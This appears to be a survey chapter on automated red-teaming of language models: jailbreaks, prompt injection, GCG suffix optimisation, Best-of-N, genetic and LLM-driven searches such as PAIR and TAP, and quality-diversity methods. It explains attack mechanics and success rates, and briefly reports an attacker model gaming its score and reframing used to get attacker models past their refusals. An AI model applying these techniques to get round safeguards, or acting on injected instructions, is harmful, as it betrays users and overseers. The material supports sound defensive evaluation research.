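# Search strategies for discovering adversarial attacks on language models

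## What an automated search for attacks does

Automated red teaming uses a program to search for inputs that make a language model break its rules. The term comes from security work, where a red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. People also do this by hand, often very well, but their work is expensive and hard to repeat on the next model, whereas a program can run the same search on every release.

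Most of these inputs are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get around the restrictions on a model's outputs. For example, a developer might train a bookshop's assistant never to give away the ending of a detective novel. The assistant refuses when a customer asks who the culprit is, but reveals the answer when the customer then asks it to play the inspector reminiscing about the case years later.

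In a prompt injection, an attacker other than the user plants an instruction in material that the model reads while working for the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate has added a line of hidden text to their CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter doesn't see the line, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as the recruiter's instructions, with no firm boundary between the two, and may act on it.

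One way to test for such failures is to run a collection of known attacks against each new model. This takes few resources and gives every model the same test, but the collection becomes outdated. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a fixed suite captures the behaviours known when it was built, while models and attack strategies keep changing. A defence can also pass by blocking little beyond the listed attacks. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attack can be reworded in endless ways.

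*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a fixed test can miss. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent encounters injected instructions while handling messages, travel plans and office work. In October 2025, the benchmark's standard injection template never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. A search that kept rewriting the injection succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, with a median of 58 queries per success. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the template succeeded in 30% of the scenarios and the search in 100%, with a median of 13 queries.

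Newer models show the same gap at lower success rates. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence attacked Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Only Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces. These worked in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. A tree search, in which another language model revised the request in response to the replies, raised those rates to 8.5% and 5.0%. Testing with the disguises alone would have made both models look almost unbreakable.

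In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest success rate against defended versions of the small model Qwen3-4B, averaged over the defences, rises from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. But the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, so the choice of cases may explain some of the difference.

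### The loop

Nasr and colleagues find that most adaptive attacks share one structure. A program proposes a candidate input, sends it to the target model (the model or agent under attack), and scores the reply. It keeps or discards the candidate, then makes new candidates by varying those it has kept. It repeats these steps until it succeeds or runs out of queries.

In the bookshop, the first candidate might ask for the ending outright and get a refusal. A second asks for help with a school essay on the plot, and the reply discusses the suspects. The program drops the first, keeps the second and tries variations on the essay request. One variation asks about the last chapter, and the reply reveals that the culprit wore livery. The next round starts from that variation. The program never needs to represent why essays work better than direct questions.

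The simplest programs create variations by swapping characters or words. Many programs now use a language model, called the attacker model, to write and revise candidate attacks. They use a judge to determine whether an attack succeeded, which may be another language model, a trained classifier or a list of refusal phrases. NIST notes that this arrangement requires only query access to each model and doesn't need a human to refine the candidates.

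Methods differ in how they carry out each part of the loop. They may vary a short string of odd characters at the end of a request, the whole request, a plan for a conversation, or the code of a program that itself writes attacks. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of red teaming, calls what is varied the state space and separates it from the goal of the search and from the operation that moves the search from one state to the next. The score may be a yes or no, or a rating on a scale. The program may keep only its best candidate, a pool of good ones whose parts it can recombine, or an archive that reserves places for different kinds of attack. The exchange with the target may last one message or many. The search may start with only a goal, or with seeds, which are examples, strategies or methods that somebody supplies in advance. It may use one attacker or several that share the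 work.

These choices can largely be made independently. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published conversational attacks from interchangeable modules so that they could, for example, replace the part that writes prompts without changing the part that decides when to start over.

### Access, budgets and success rates

The methods a search can use depend on its access to the target model. With white-box access, it can use the model's weights and gradients to calculate which changes to an input would make a given reply more likely. With black-box access, it receives only the replies, so it has to test a change to find its effect. Nasr and colleagues recognise a case in between, where the target also returns the probabilities it assigned to possible words. Outsiders usually have black-box access to commercial models, but they can develop an attack on a model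 with public weights and then try it on the closed one. An attack that also works on the closed model is said to have transferred.

The query budget is the number of calls to the target that a search may make, and it varies widely. The black-box search in *The Attacker Moves Second* stopped at 800 queries per scenario. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a white-box method, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimise one suffix of 20 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). A report of a successful search therefore means little unless it includes the budget.

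The usual measure of success is the attack success rate, which is the share of test goals for which the judge counts at least one attack as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading because it suggests a share of attacks. Some studies do report a share of attacks, including Franco's, which tried six disguises on each of the 7,826 goals and had 80 confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 in 46,956 attempts. Even if each success was on a different goal, the disguises would have worked on only about 1% of goals, still far below the rate for the tree search, which made one scored attempt per goal. The tree search therefore has the higher success rate by either measure, but other comparisons may depend on which measure is used. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*,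 found that changing the judge or the number of attempts can also change how attacks rank.

A success rate also doesn't show which kinds of attack succeeded. An attack class is a group of attacks that work in the same way, such as role play, gradual escalation over a conversation, or optimised suffixes. NIST's account of the mechanisms helps distinguish some classes. Role play creates a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. An encoding puts the request in a form that the model can read but that its safety training did not cover. Two attacks with no words in common can belong to the same class, so a search may produce thousands of differently worded attacks from a single class.

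### Scores that a search can climb

At the start of a search against a well-defended model, every candidate fails. A binary score gives them all zero, so the search has no basis for choosing which failure to build on. Nasr and colleagues conclude that such a score essentially turns the problem into a random search. A graded score separates the failures. In the bookshop example, a flat refusal might score 0, a discussion of the suspects 0.3, the remark about livery 0.6 and the butler's name 1. Only the butler's name counts as a success, but the search can use the other scores to choose which failure to vary next.

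In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) took three optimisers that developers use to improve prompts for ordinary tasks and set them to raise a danger score between 0 and 1 assigned by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The average score, which is not an attack success rate, rose from 0.09 to 0.79 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Because the optimisers were targeting this score, the increase is better evidence that the optimisation worked than of how much harm the replies could do.

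A graded score helps only if it varies in the region where the search is stuck. One published scale, StrongREJECT, which Nguyen and colleagues used for one of their judges, shows the difficulty. The judge decides whether the reply refuses (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0), then rates how specific and how convincing it is, *s* and *c*, each from 1 to 5. The score is

(1 − *r*)(*s* + *c* − 2) / 8.

A reply with ratings of 3 and 4 scores 0.625 and passes the threshold of 0.5, while one with ratings of 2 and 3 scores 0.375 and fails. Every refusal scores exactly 0, however near the model came to answering. This is sensible for counting successes, but it guides a search no better than a yes-or-no score until some candidate gets past outright refusal. White-box methods can avoid this problem by measuring the probability of a compliant opening, which can rise while the model still refuses. In their black-box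 search, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker model the target's actual outputs along with a score from 1 to 10.

Scoring also has a problem at the top of the scale. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) note in *Rainbow Teaming* that once a candidate has the maximum score, scoring cannot identify a better one. Their judge therefore compares two replies and picks the more unsafe one.

An automated search optimizes the score it is given, even if that score doesn't measure what its designers intended. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker model learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. This earned a high score but showed almost nothing about the defence. Such cases are a good reason to guide the search with one scorer and count the successes with a different judge. Franco used a panel of five models as the judge, which confirmed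 between 15.5% and 93.8% of the successes the first scorer had flagged, depending on the target and the attack.

### Repeated attempts

Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so an input that fails today may work on the next try. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all of *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

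1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a *p* = 2% chance of success and the attacker makes *n* = 100 attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The attacker therefore has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance passes 50% at the 35th attempt.

In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old open model from Meta, using the original wording and no attack. With one reply per request, their StrongREJECT-style judge counted no successes. When they repeated each request to get 100 replies, the judge counted successes on half of the requests.

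The formula is easy to misapply because *p* differs from goal to goal. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models it as a spread of values (a Beta distribution) instead of a single number. If half the goals are impossible and attempts on the other half succeed 4% of the time, the average is still 2%, but 100 attempts per goal will break about 49% of the goals instead of 87%. Repeated attempts also help only if their results can differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which a hundred draws per goal sent the same string to a target with its randomness turned off. It suggests counting the distinct replies to check for this.

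The chance of a judge error also grows with the number of attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a hundred, if its errors are independent. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter count, treating a goal as broken only if every attempt succeeds. By that standard, an attack that works nine times in ten has only a 35% chance of passing ten trials. This count is useful for measuring how reliable an attack is, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

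The formula gives the baseline that an adaptive search should beat. Independent attempts don't change *p*, whereas scoring and selection are supposed to raise it from one round to the next. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask for evidence that new jailbreak methods outperform plain resampling if they count any success among many tries.

### Finding one attack and mapping many

Attack success rate is the share of goals for which at least one attack works. A search that breaks every goal therefore scores 100%, whether it uses one trick or twenty. How much this difference matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

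Refuting a claim of robustness takes only one attack that works. Nasr and colleagues took this approach to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. A developer who wants to repair a model needs to find many kinds of attack, since a fix for role-play attacks may do nothing about encoded ones. Samvelyan and colleagues argue for variety because a diagnosis that stops at one kind of attack misses the others, and because safety training needs examples of many kinds. OpenAI's 2024 paper *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* also aims to build an attacker that generates many diverse attacks rather than just one that works.

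Finding a single attack and mapping classes of attack require different behaviour from the search loop. The quick way to find one attack is to build on the best candidate so far and stop at the first success. If the search continues, building on the best candidate tends to produce similar attacks. *CART* (2026), which describes a red-teaming system that adapts to its own results, notes that an early success can lead the search toward similar strategies. In the extreme case, called diversity collapse, the search narrows to variants of one successful attack. To map attack classes, a program has to use queries on kinds of attack that are currently doing badly.

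Franco's figures suggest what a narrow search would miss. Tree search succeeded in 5.0% of attempts against Fable 5 and 8.8% against its successor, Fable 5.1. The success rate of one-shot persuasion, which reframes the request once and makes no use of the reply, rose from 0.4% to 7.6%. The attacker model also changed between the two rounds, so the size of the jump is uncertain. An evaluator who ran only tree search would have seen a modest decline in robustness and missed that a much less laborious kind of attack had started to work.

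A search can have a high success rate without finding anything new. The black-box search in *The Attacker Moves Second* tried encodings, foreign languages, poems, computer code and fake system logs, and it broke most of the systems it was tested on. Nasr and colleagues looked through its output and noticed no completely new strategies, only ones already in the literature or on the internet.

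## Searching over the wording of a single prompt

Many automated searches change only the text of one message. Some append a string of tokens to the request, while others misspell it, reword it or embed it in a story. The part of the message a search can change limits which classes of attack it can find, however large its query budget.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

The best-known search of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box method from Zou, Wang and colleagues' *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It leaves the user's request unchanged and optimises a 20-token suffix.

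For each request, the attacker writes a target opening for the reply, in which the model agrees and restates the request. GCG then searches for a suffix, scoring candidates by how likely they make this opening. The theory is that a model that begins by agreeing will go on to comply. Zou and colleagues chose not to target a complete harmful answer, because a request has many possible answers and a suffix fitted to one of them would be little use for other requests. They also warn against targeting a single word of agreement, since a suffix could produce it by changing the subject to something harmless.

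The score is the token-forcing loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole target opening:

*L*(*x*) = −log [*p*(*t*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*t*₂ | *x*, *t*₁) × … × *p*(*t*ₙ | *x*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)]

Here *x* is the input, including the suffix, and *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the tokens of the opening. Suppose an opening has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.004, so the loss is about 5.5 (using natural logarithms). If a new suffix raises the first probability to 0.02, the loss falls to about 4.8. The lower loss identifies the better suffix, even though nearly every reply is still a refusal.

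Trying every possible one-token swap in a suffix would find the best one, but with 20 positions and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, this means running the model about 640,000 times. GCG uses the gradient to avoid nearly all of these trials. It represents each suffix token as a list with one number per vocabulary token, which is 1 for the token in use and 0 for every other token. A single backward pass through the model then gives the slope of the loss with respect to each number, which provides a rough estimate of how much every swap would change the loss.

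The estimates are rough because a slope describes a slight shift towards a new token, while a real swap replaces the old token completely. GCG therefore uses the slopes only to shortlist the 256 most promising tokens for each position, or 5,120 swaps in all. It picks 512 of these at random, fewer than one in a thousand of all possible swaps, and runs the model on each resulting suffix. It adopts the one with the lowest loss, even if the current suffix had a lower one, then recomputes the slopes and repeats the process for 500 steps.

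GCG differs little from AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that also ranked swaps by gradient but chose one position in advance and tested swaps only there. Zou and colleagues used both methods to try to make Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, output exact harmful strings, with the same number of trials per step. AutoPrompt succeeded on 3% of the strings and GCG on 57%.

GCG can also optimise one suffix for many requests by summing their losses and gradients. It adds a new request only when the suffix works on the earlier ones. In 2023, a suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama 2 7B Chat.

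Some suffixes also worked on models they weren't optimised for. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on the small open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then tested them on commercial models with 388 requests. The best single suffix worked on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 34.5% to GPT-4, compared with 1.8% and 8.0% without a suffix. It worked on no more than 1.8% of requests to Claude 2. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which may be why OpenAI's models were more vulnerable. Longer optimisation didn't always improve transfer, which rose in the first half of a run and then declined as the suffix overfitted the open models.

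GCG usually finds unreadable suffixes because it swaps one token at a time and ranks the results only by loss. The típical result is a jumble of word fragments, code and punctuation, which a filter can look for because it is very improbable as language. Readable attacks aren't strictly ruled out, since some of the about 10^90 possible 20-token suffixes are ordinary sentences. However, GCG cannot reword the request, and 20 tokens leave little room for a story.

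### How well suffixes work on newer models

Published success rates for GCG vary widely, even for one old model. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects rates for Llama 2 7B that range from 23.7% to 88%, partly because they measure different things. The 88% is for a shared suffix on the requests used to optimise it, whereas Zou and colleagues report 56% for suffixes optimised one request at a time. In *Sockpuppetting*'s own tests, GCG did about as well as the request alone on Gemma and Llama 3.1, though an early stopping rule may have weakened the attack.

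Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested three open models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters and found lower success rates on the larger ones. They also found that checking only how a reply begins greatly overstates success, compared with having GPT-4o judge the reply's meaning. This is a problem for GCG because its loss depends only on the beginning of the reply.

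Attacks developed on open models also now transfer less often to commercial ones. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG to prompt injection in AgentDojo, placing optimised tokens on both sides of the malicious instruction. Injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, succeeded in 22% to 36% of runs on larger Qwen models, but in fewer than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

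Models with public weights remain exposed because an attacker can optimise against them directly. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which coding agents redesign GCG, started from 33 published attacks. The strongest of these, a refinement of GCG called I-GCG, got 47.5% of 40 harmful queries past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open safety filter from OpenAI.

### Random search

A suffix search can work without gradients by using the probability that the model will begin by agreeing. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes a search that starts with a 25-token suffix. Each step changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position and keeps the change if it raises the probability of a compliant first word, for up to 10,000 steps. The target has to return word probabilities, which OpenAI's models did at the time but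 Anthropic's did not.

The attack combined the search with a long handwritten template, which contained the suffix and gave the model rules to follow. For difficult requests, the search started from a suffix that had already worked on an easier one. The success rates on 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge, show what each part added.

| Target model | Template alone | With random search | With random search and a reused suffix |
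|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat (2023) | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (2024) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B (2024) | 20% | 84% | 100% |

Results on two other models show how much the attack depended on the handwritten template. Against the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, the standard template failed on every request, and adding random search barely helped. A rewritten template worked on 72% of requests before any search, and on all of them with search and a reused suffix. Against R2D2, an open model whose developers had trained it to resist GCG, the standard template with search and a reused suffix worked on only 12% of requests. A different prompt, which included an example of a model complying, worked on 90%. Random search over 25 tokens could not have produced that prompt, so it took people to discover that R2D2's training had dealt with one class of attack and left the model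 open to another.

The evidence on how much gradients help is mixed. Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient shortlist with random tokens and changed nothing else. In two of AgentDojo's four settings, the random version succeeded against Qwen3-4B in about 33% of runs, compared with about 25% for the gradient version. *Claudini* found that GCG did better than random search when it gave 33 methods the same amount of computation to make five open models output random strings of tokens. GCG's average loss was 4.43, compared with 12.33 for random search without its template (lower is better).

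In the random-string test, an attack can succeed only by optimising well, because the string has no meaning to exploit. There may be many ways to get a model to agree to a request, however, and testing random swaps in large batches may be enough to find one. If so, gradients matter less for jailbreaks and injections than GCG's design suggests, though Hofer and colleagues' evidence for this comes from one small model.

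### Best-of-N

Best-of-N jailbreaking also does without a graded score. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) scramble the letters of a request, capitalise some at random and corrupt others, then send the result to the target. If the reply is harmless, they return to the original request and alter it again. No attempt builds on an earlier one, so the method is repeated sampling rather than hill climbing.

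With up to 10,000 attempts per request, the method succeeded on 89% of 159 requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sending each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once in its original form succeeded on 0.6% of them, while the method succeeded on 41% with 100 attempts per request.

Hughes and colleagues also compared the method with repeating the unaltered request. With 500 attempts, altered requests succeeded on 56% of goals with GPT-4o and 68% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates were 22 and 3.5 times those from repetition alone, so the gains don't come only from making more attempts.

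The alterations don't seem to contribute a reusable trick, however. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, the prompts worked 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24% on GPT-4o and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also found no significant link between the successful alterations and the content of the requests. A developer can use Best-of-N to learn that a request gets through within a certain number of attempts, but can learn little from its successes about what to repair.

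The success rate also grew smoothly enough to forecast. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve

−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*),

where ASR is the attack success rate, *N* is the number of attempts, and *a* and *b* are constants for each model. With *b* = 0.3, every tenfold increase in *N* halves the left-hand side, so a success rate of 40% would rise to 63% and then to 80%. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law, and attributes a later change in the curve's shape to the limited size of the datasets. A forecast within one order of magnitude may survive that objection, but one far beyond the data looks unsafe.

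Best-of-N can find only distorted copies of the original request, because it never rewords the request, adds a reason for it or changes who is asking. *Depth, Not Breadth* tested the method with 100 attempts per goal on three open models from 2024. It succeeded on 89% of goals with Llama 3.1 8B, 92% with Qwen2.5 7B and 62% with Gemma 2 9B. When the same models first had to assess the request themselves, under a published defence called SAGE, it succeeded on at most 3%. Evidently, a model told to assess the garbled request can still recognise it. Neither study covers the leading models of 2026.

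### Genetic algorithms

GCG and random search keep a single suffix from one step to the next, while a genetic algorithm keeps a population of prompts so that it can combine the strengths of several.

Suppose four prompts to the bookshop's assistant have fitness scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. Selection drops the two with the lowest scores and keeps the other two as parents. One is a request for help with an essay, and the other is a complaint from a reader whose copy is missing its last pages. Crossover combines parts of both into a prompt from a reader who can't finish an essay because the book's last pages are missing. Mutation then changes a detail, for example by replacing the essay with a quiz. The program scores the new prompts, adds them to the population and selects again.

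The results of a genetic algorithm depend on which units of text it recombines. In 2023, Raz Lapid and colleagues applied one to strings of tokens, looking for a universal attack without using gradients. Their method searches much the same space as GCG, and in the equal-computation test in *Claudini* its average loss was 10.51, better than random search but far behind GCG. AutoDAN, also from 2023, recombines whole sentences and paragraphs and uses a language model to make the mutations, as Shelar and Desell (2025) explain in *ToxSearch*. Prompts joined at a sentence boundary usually stay readable, unlike prompts cut at an arbitrary token. AutoDAN can therefore produce stories and framings that would be nearly unreachable by swapping tokens, but it gives up the unreadable suffixes.

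### Language models as the mutation step

Random mutation doesn't use what the target said. A language model can read a refusal and revise the prompt in response. If the bookshop's assistant refuses because the customer might not have finished the novel, the model can rewrite the prompt as a message from a customer who has.

In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Patrick Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023, an attacker model receives its prompt, the target's reply and a judge's score after each attempt, then writes a revised prompt. Each revision goes to the target as a fresh message, so the attack is still a single prompt. By default, according to *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026), PAIR runs 30 of these sequences of revisions for up to three rounds each. It therefore makes at most 90 attempts, compared with 256,000 trials for GCG.

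TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) adds branching by having the attacker model write several revisions of each surviving prompt. The program discards off-topic revisions, sends the rest to the target, scores the replies and keeps only the best few prompts for the next round. Hofer and colleagues ran a version without the topic check for up to five rounds. It started from three roots, wrote three revisions of each surviving prompt and kept at most eight prompts after each round, so a full run tested about a hundred candidates.

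GPTFuzzer is named after fuzzing, the practice of testing software with large numbers of altered inputs. It starts with human-written jailbreak templates and uses a language model to rewrite them. Shelar and Desell cite success rates above 85% for it on ChatGPT and Llama 2, both models from 2023. Since a template can hold any request, GPTFuzzer finds reusable framings, whereas PAIR and TAP can fit the framing to the request.

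All three methods can express reworded requests, role play, false authority and appeals to a good cause. They are poorly suited to finding unreadable suffixes, because a language model writes fluent text. Whether fluent prompts or unreadable suffixes work better depends on the target model. In results that Andriushchenko and colleagues collected from earlier papers, GCG succeeded on 54% of requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, PAIR on 10% and TAP on 4%. Against R2D2, which was trained to resist suffixes, GCG succeeded on 6%, PAIR on 48% and TAP on 61%. The papers used different requests and judges, so the exact gaps mean little, but the ranking on R2D2 is the reverse of the ranking on Llama 2.

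Fluent attacks have the advantage on newer models. In their 2026 prompt injection tests, Hofer and colleagues found that TAP succeeded in 44.6% of runs against Qwen3-4B, compared with 23.0% for GCG. TAP was also faster, taking about 0.6 hours per run compared with 1.5 for GCG. Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded in only 4.5% of runs. It succeeded at least once in four separate runs on about 14% of the test cases. A similar tree search also succeeded in fewer than one in ten attempts in Franco's tests of 2026 Anthropic models.

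Different kinds of injection also worked on different models. A fake order from an administrator often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt, so no search was needed. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders and continued the user's task. The injections that did work on it presented the malicious action as part of that task, and a search over suffixes cannot rewrite a fake order in this way.

This kind of search depends heavily on the attacker model. Hofer and colleagues also used TAP to search for a single injection that would work across many tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, the injection found with GPT-5 mini as the attacker model succeeded in 10.7% of runs, and the one found with GPT-5 succeeded in 45.2%. For injections written for one task, the same change of attacker model raised the success rate only from 36.6% to 44.6%.

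Attacker models may also refuse the task. When the search with GPT-5 mini failed, 37% of the final injections were empty because the model had refused to write one. Describing the work as a defensive security test cut that share to 2%, though polite refusals in the correct format rose from 10% to 21%. Sometimes the attacker model wrote a proper injection but included a warning to the target that the text was malicious.

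### Prompt optimisers as attackers

Ordinary prompt optimisers have the same structure as PAIR, and turning one into an attacker requires little more than changing the score it optimises. In March 2026, Shamsi and colleagues did this with three optimisers and obtained average danger scores that varied a good deal by model.

| Target model | Before | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.090 | 0.746 | 0.477 | 0.792 |
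| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.581 | 0.469 | 0.623 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.103 | 0.236 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.704 | 0.734 | 0.774 |

SIMBA ranked first on every model, using at most four optimisation steps. MIPROv2 ranked second on the two open models and GEPA ranked second on the two closed ones, so the results don't support a general ranking of MIPROv2 and GEPA.

The optimisers changed only the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model, and left the users' requests as they were. They can find general instructions that weaken a model's refusals, but they cannot disguise a particular request or tailor a story to it. Anyone who runs a model, or builds on one through an interface that accepts a system prompt, can use this attack, but someone typing into a finished chatbot cannot. The search started from a one-line instruction to answer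 every question. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, that line alone scored 0.645, and the search added little.

### Which edits help: ToxSearch

Most of these methods offer little evidence about which changes to a prompt do the work. ToxSearch, Shelar and Desell's search for prompts that draw toxic replies, comes closer, because it treats each kind of edit as a separate operator. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) describes an earlier system, EvoTox, which asks a language model for several rephrasings of one parent question and scores the replies for toxicity. In one version, the model also sees the score of the parent. ToxSearch replaces the single parent with a population and the single instruction to rephrase with twelve operators. (Its successor, ToxSearch-S, belongs to the next section.)

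ToxSearch starts with 100 harmful questions. The target model answers each one, and Google's Perspective API rates the answer's toxicity from 0 to 1. Prompts that score at least 70% of the current best score become elites, and the program removes those that score 3% of the best or less. An earlier version with a fixed population size soon converged on a single topic. Because the thresholds depend on the best score, the number of survivors can grow, and weaker prompts on other topics stay available as parents.

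Normally the program picks one elite and one ordinary prompt as parents. If five generations pass without a new best score, it adds a second ordinary prompt for variety. If the average score is falling, it adds a second elite instead. It then applies ten mutations to every parent and two crossovers to every pair, so two parents yield up to 22 new prompts and three yield up to 36. The mutations include replacing a word with a synonym or an antonym, negating a phrase, translating the prompt into Hindi and back, adding typing errors, and changing the style. One crossover pairs similar sentences from the two parents, and the other uses a language model to merge their content.

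In ten runs of 50 generations, Llama 3.1 8B both wrote the prompts and answered them. Each of the twelve edit operators made prompts worse on average, with mean changes between −0.06 and −0.18. The search still advanced because selection kept the edits that improved the prompt.

Shelar and Desell conclude that small wording changes work best when the search budget is limited. Antonym replacement produced an elite prompt 6.3% of the time and an unusable one only 4.8% of the time. Showing the model the ten most toxic prompts so far and asking for another produced an elite 8.3% of the time, but 44% of the resulting prompts were unusable. Introducing typing errors or fusing prompts produced unusable prompts more than half the time.

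The statistics support only part of that conclusion. Of the 66 pairs of operators, 34 differed significantly in how often they produced unusable prompts. Only one pair differed significantly in how often they produced elites, and that difference barely passed the threshold. ToxSearch therefore gives good evidence about which edits waste queries, but weak evidence about which find the most toxic prompts. The unusable prompts were also partly due to Llama 3.1 8B refusing to write toxic prompts, so the operators might rank differently with another attacker model.

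ToxSearch also allows the question to change. Some operators add a hateful theme or reverse the meaning of a sentence, and the program keeps the result if the answer scores higher for toxicity. Because the search covers changes of topic as well as rewording, a high score may mean that it found a nastier question rather than a way past a refusal. Toxicity, which Perspective API defines roughly as rudeness that would drive people out of a discussion, is also different from useful help with something dangerous.

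To measure transfer, Shelar and Desell tried 437 elite prompts on six other small open models. The average toxicity was 0.342 on Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.158 and 0.240 on the others, which is 30% to 54% lower. The two smaller Llama 3.2 models averaged 0.158 and 0.193, below both Qwen2.5 7B at 0.240 and Mistral 7B at 0.208, and they refused far more often. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that transfer was strongest within the Llama family.

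Part of the drop may be due to chance rather than the change of model. ToxSearch scores each prompt on a single random reply and keeps the highest scorers, so some of the 437 probably scored high by luck, and their average might also have fallen if they had been retested on Llama 3.1 8B. Even so, some prompts scored above 0.40 on several of the other models, and the highest reached 0.543.

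## Keeping a varied collection of attacks

A search that selects only for success can lose its variety within a few generations, which is called diversity collapse. Suppose one prompt in a population of 64 scores far above the rest, and it and its descendants each leave two survivors per generation. Their number doubles each generation, so they fill the population after six. From then on, crossover can only combine near-copies, and every mutation starts from the same trick.

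Settling early on one or a few good solutions hurts even a search for a single strong attack, because the search may have to go through worse prompts to reach a better one. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, note that designers have tried many remedies, such as mutating more when progress stalls or favouring unusual candidates. These help, but the searches still tend to settle early. In quality-diversity search, a candidate has to beat only others of its own kind.

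### MAP-Elites

Most of this work is based on Mouret and Clune's algorithm, MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites). In one of their examples, an engineer may want the fastest robot of every height and weight instead of the fastest overall. The user supplies a fitness function, here speed, and chooses the features that should vary, here height and weight. Dividing each feature into intervals produces a grid. The archive stores at most one robot per cell, the fastest found so far, called the cell's elite.

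The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Generate some random solutions, measure the fitness and features of each, and place it in the matching cell. If two land in the same cell, keep the fitter one.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of its elite, by mutation or by crossover with another elite.
3. Measure the fitness and features of the copy to find out which cell it belongs to.
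4. If that cell is empty or its elite is less fit, store the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Every occupied cell has the same chance of supplying the next parent. In an archive with 100 occupied cells, the best solution is the parent 1% of the time, however much better it is than the others, so it cannot dominate the search. Its descendants can still improve other cells, because a changed copy may land in a different cell from its parent. Mouret and Clune cite a 2015 experiment in which searching all the cells together produced better elites than searching for each cell separately.

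Some cells may stay empty, which could mean either that no solution with those features exists or that the search failed to find one.

### Rainbow Teaming

In 2024, Samvelyan and colleagues applied MAP-Elites to jailbreaks in a method called Rainbow Teaming. Its grid has ten risk categories, which describe the harm a prompt asks for, and ten attack styles, such as role play, misspellings and false authority. Meta used the method to find adversarial prompts for Llama 3, according to *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a page from the French computer science laboratory LORIA.

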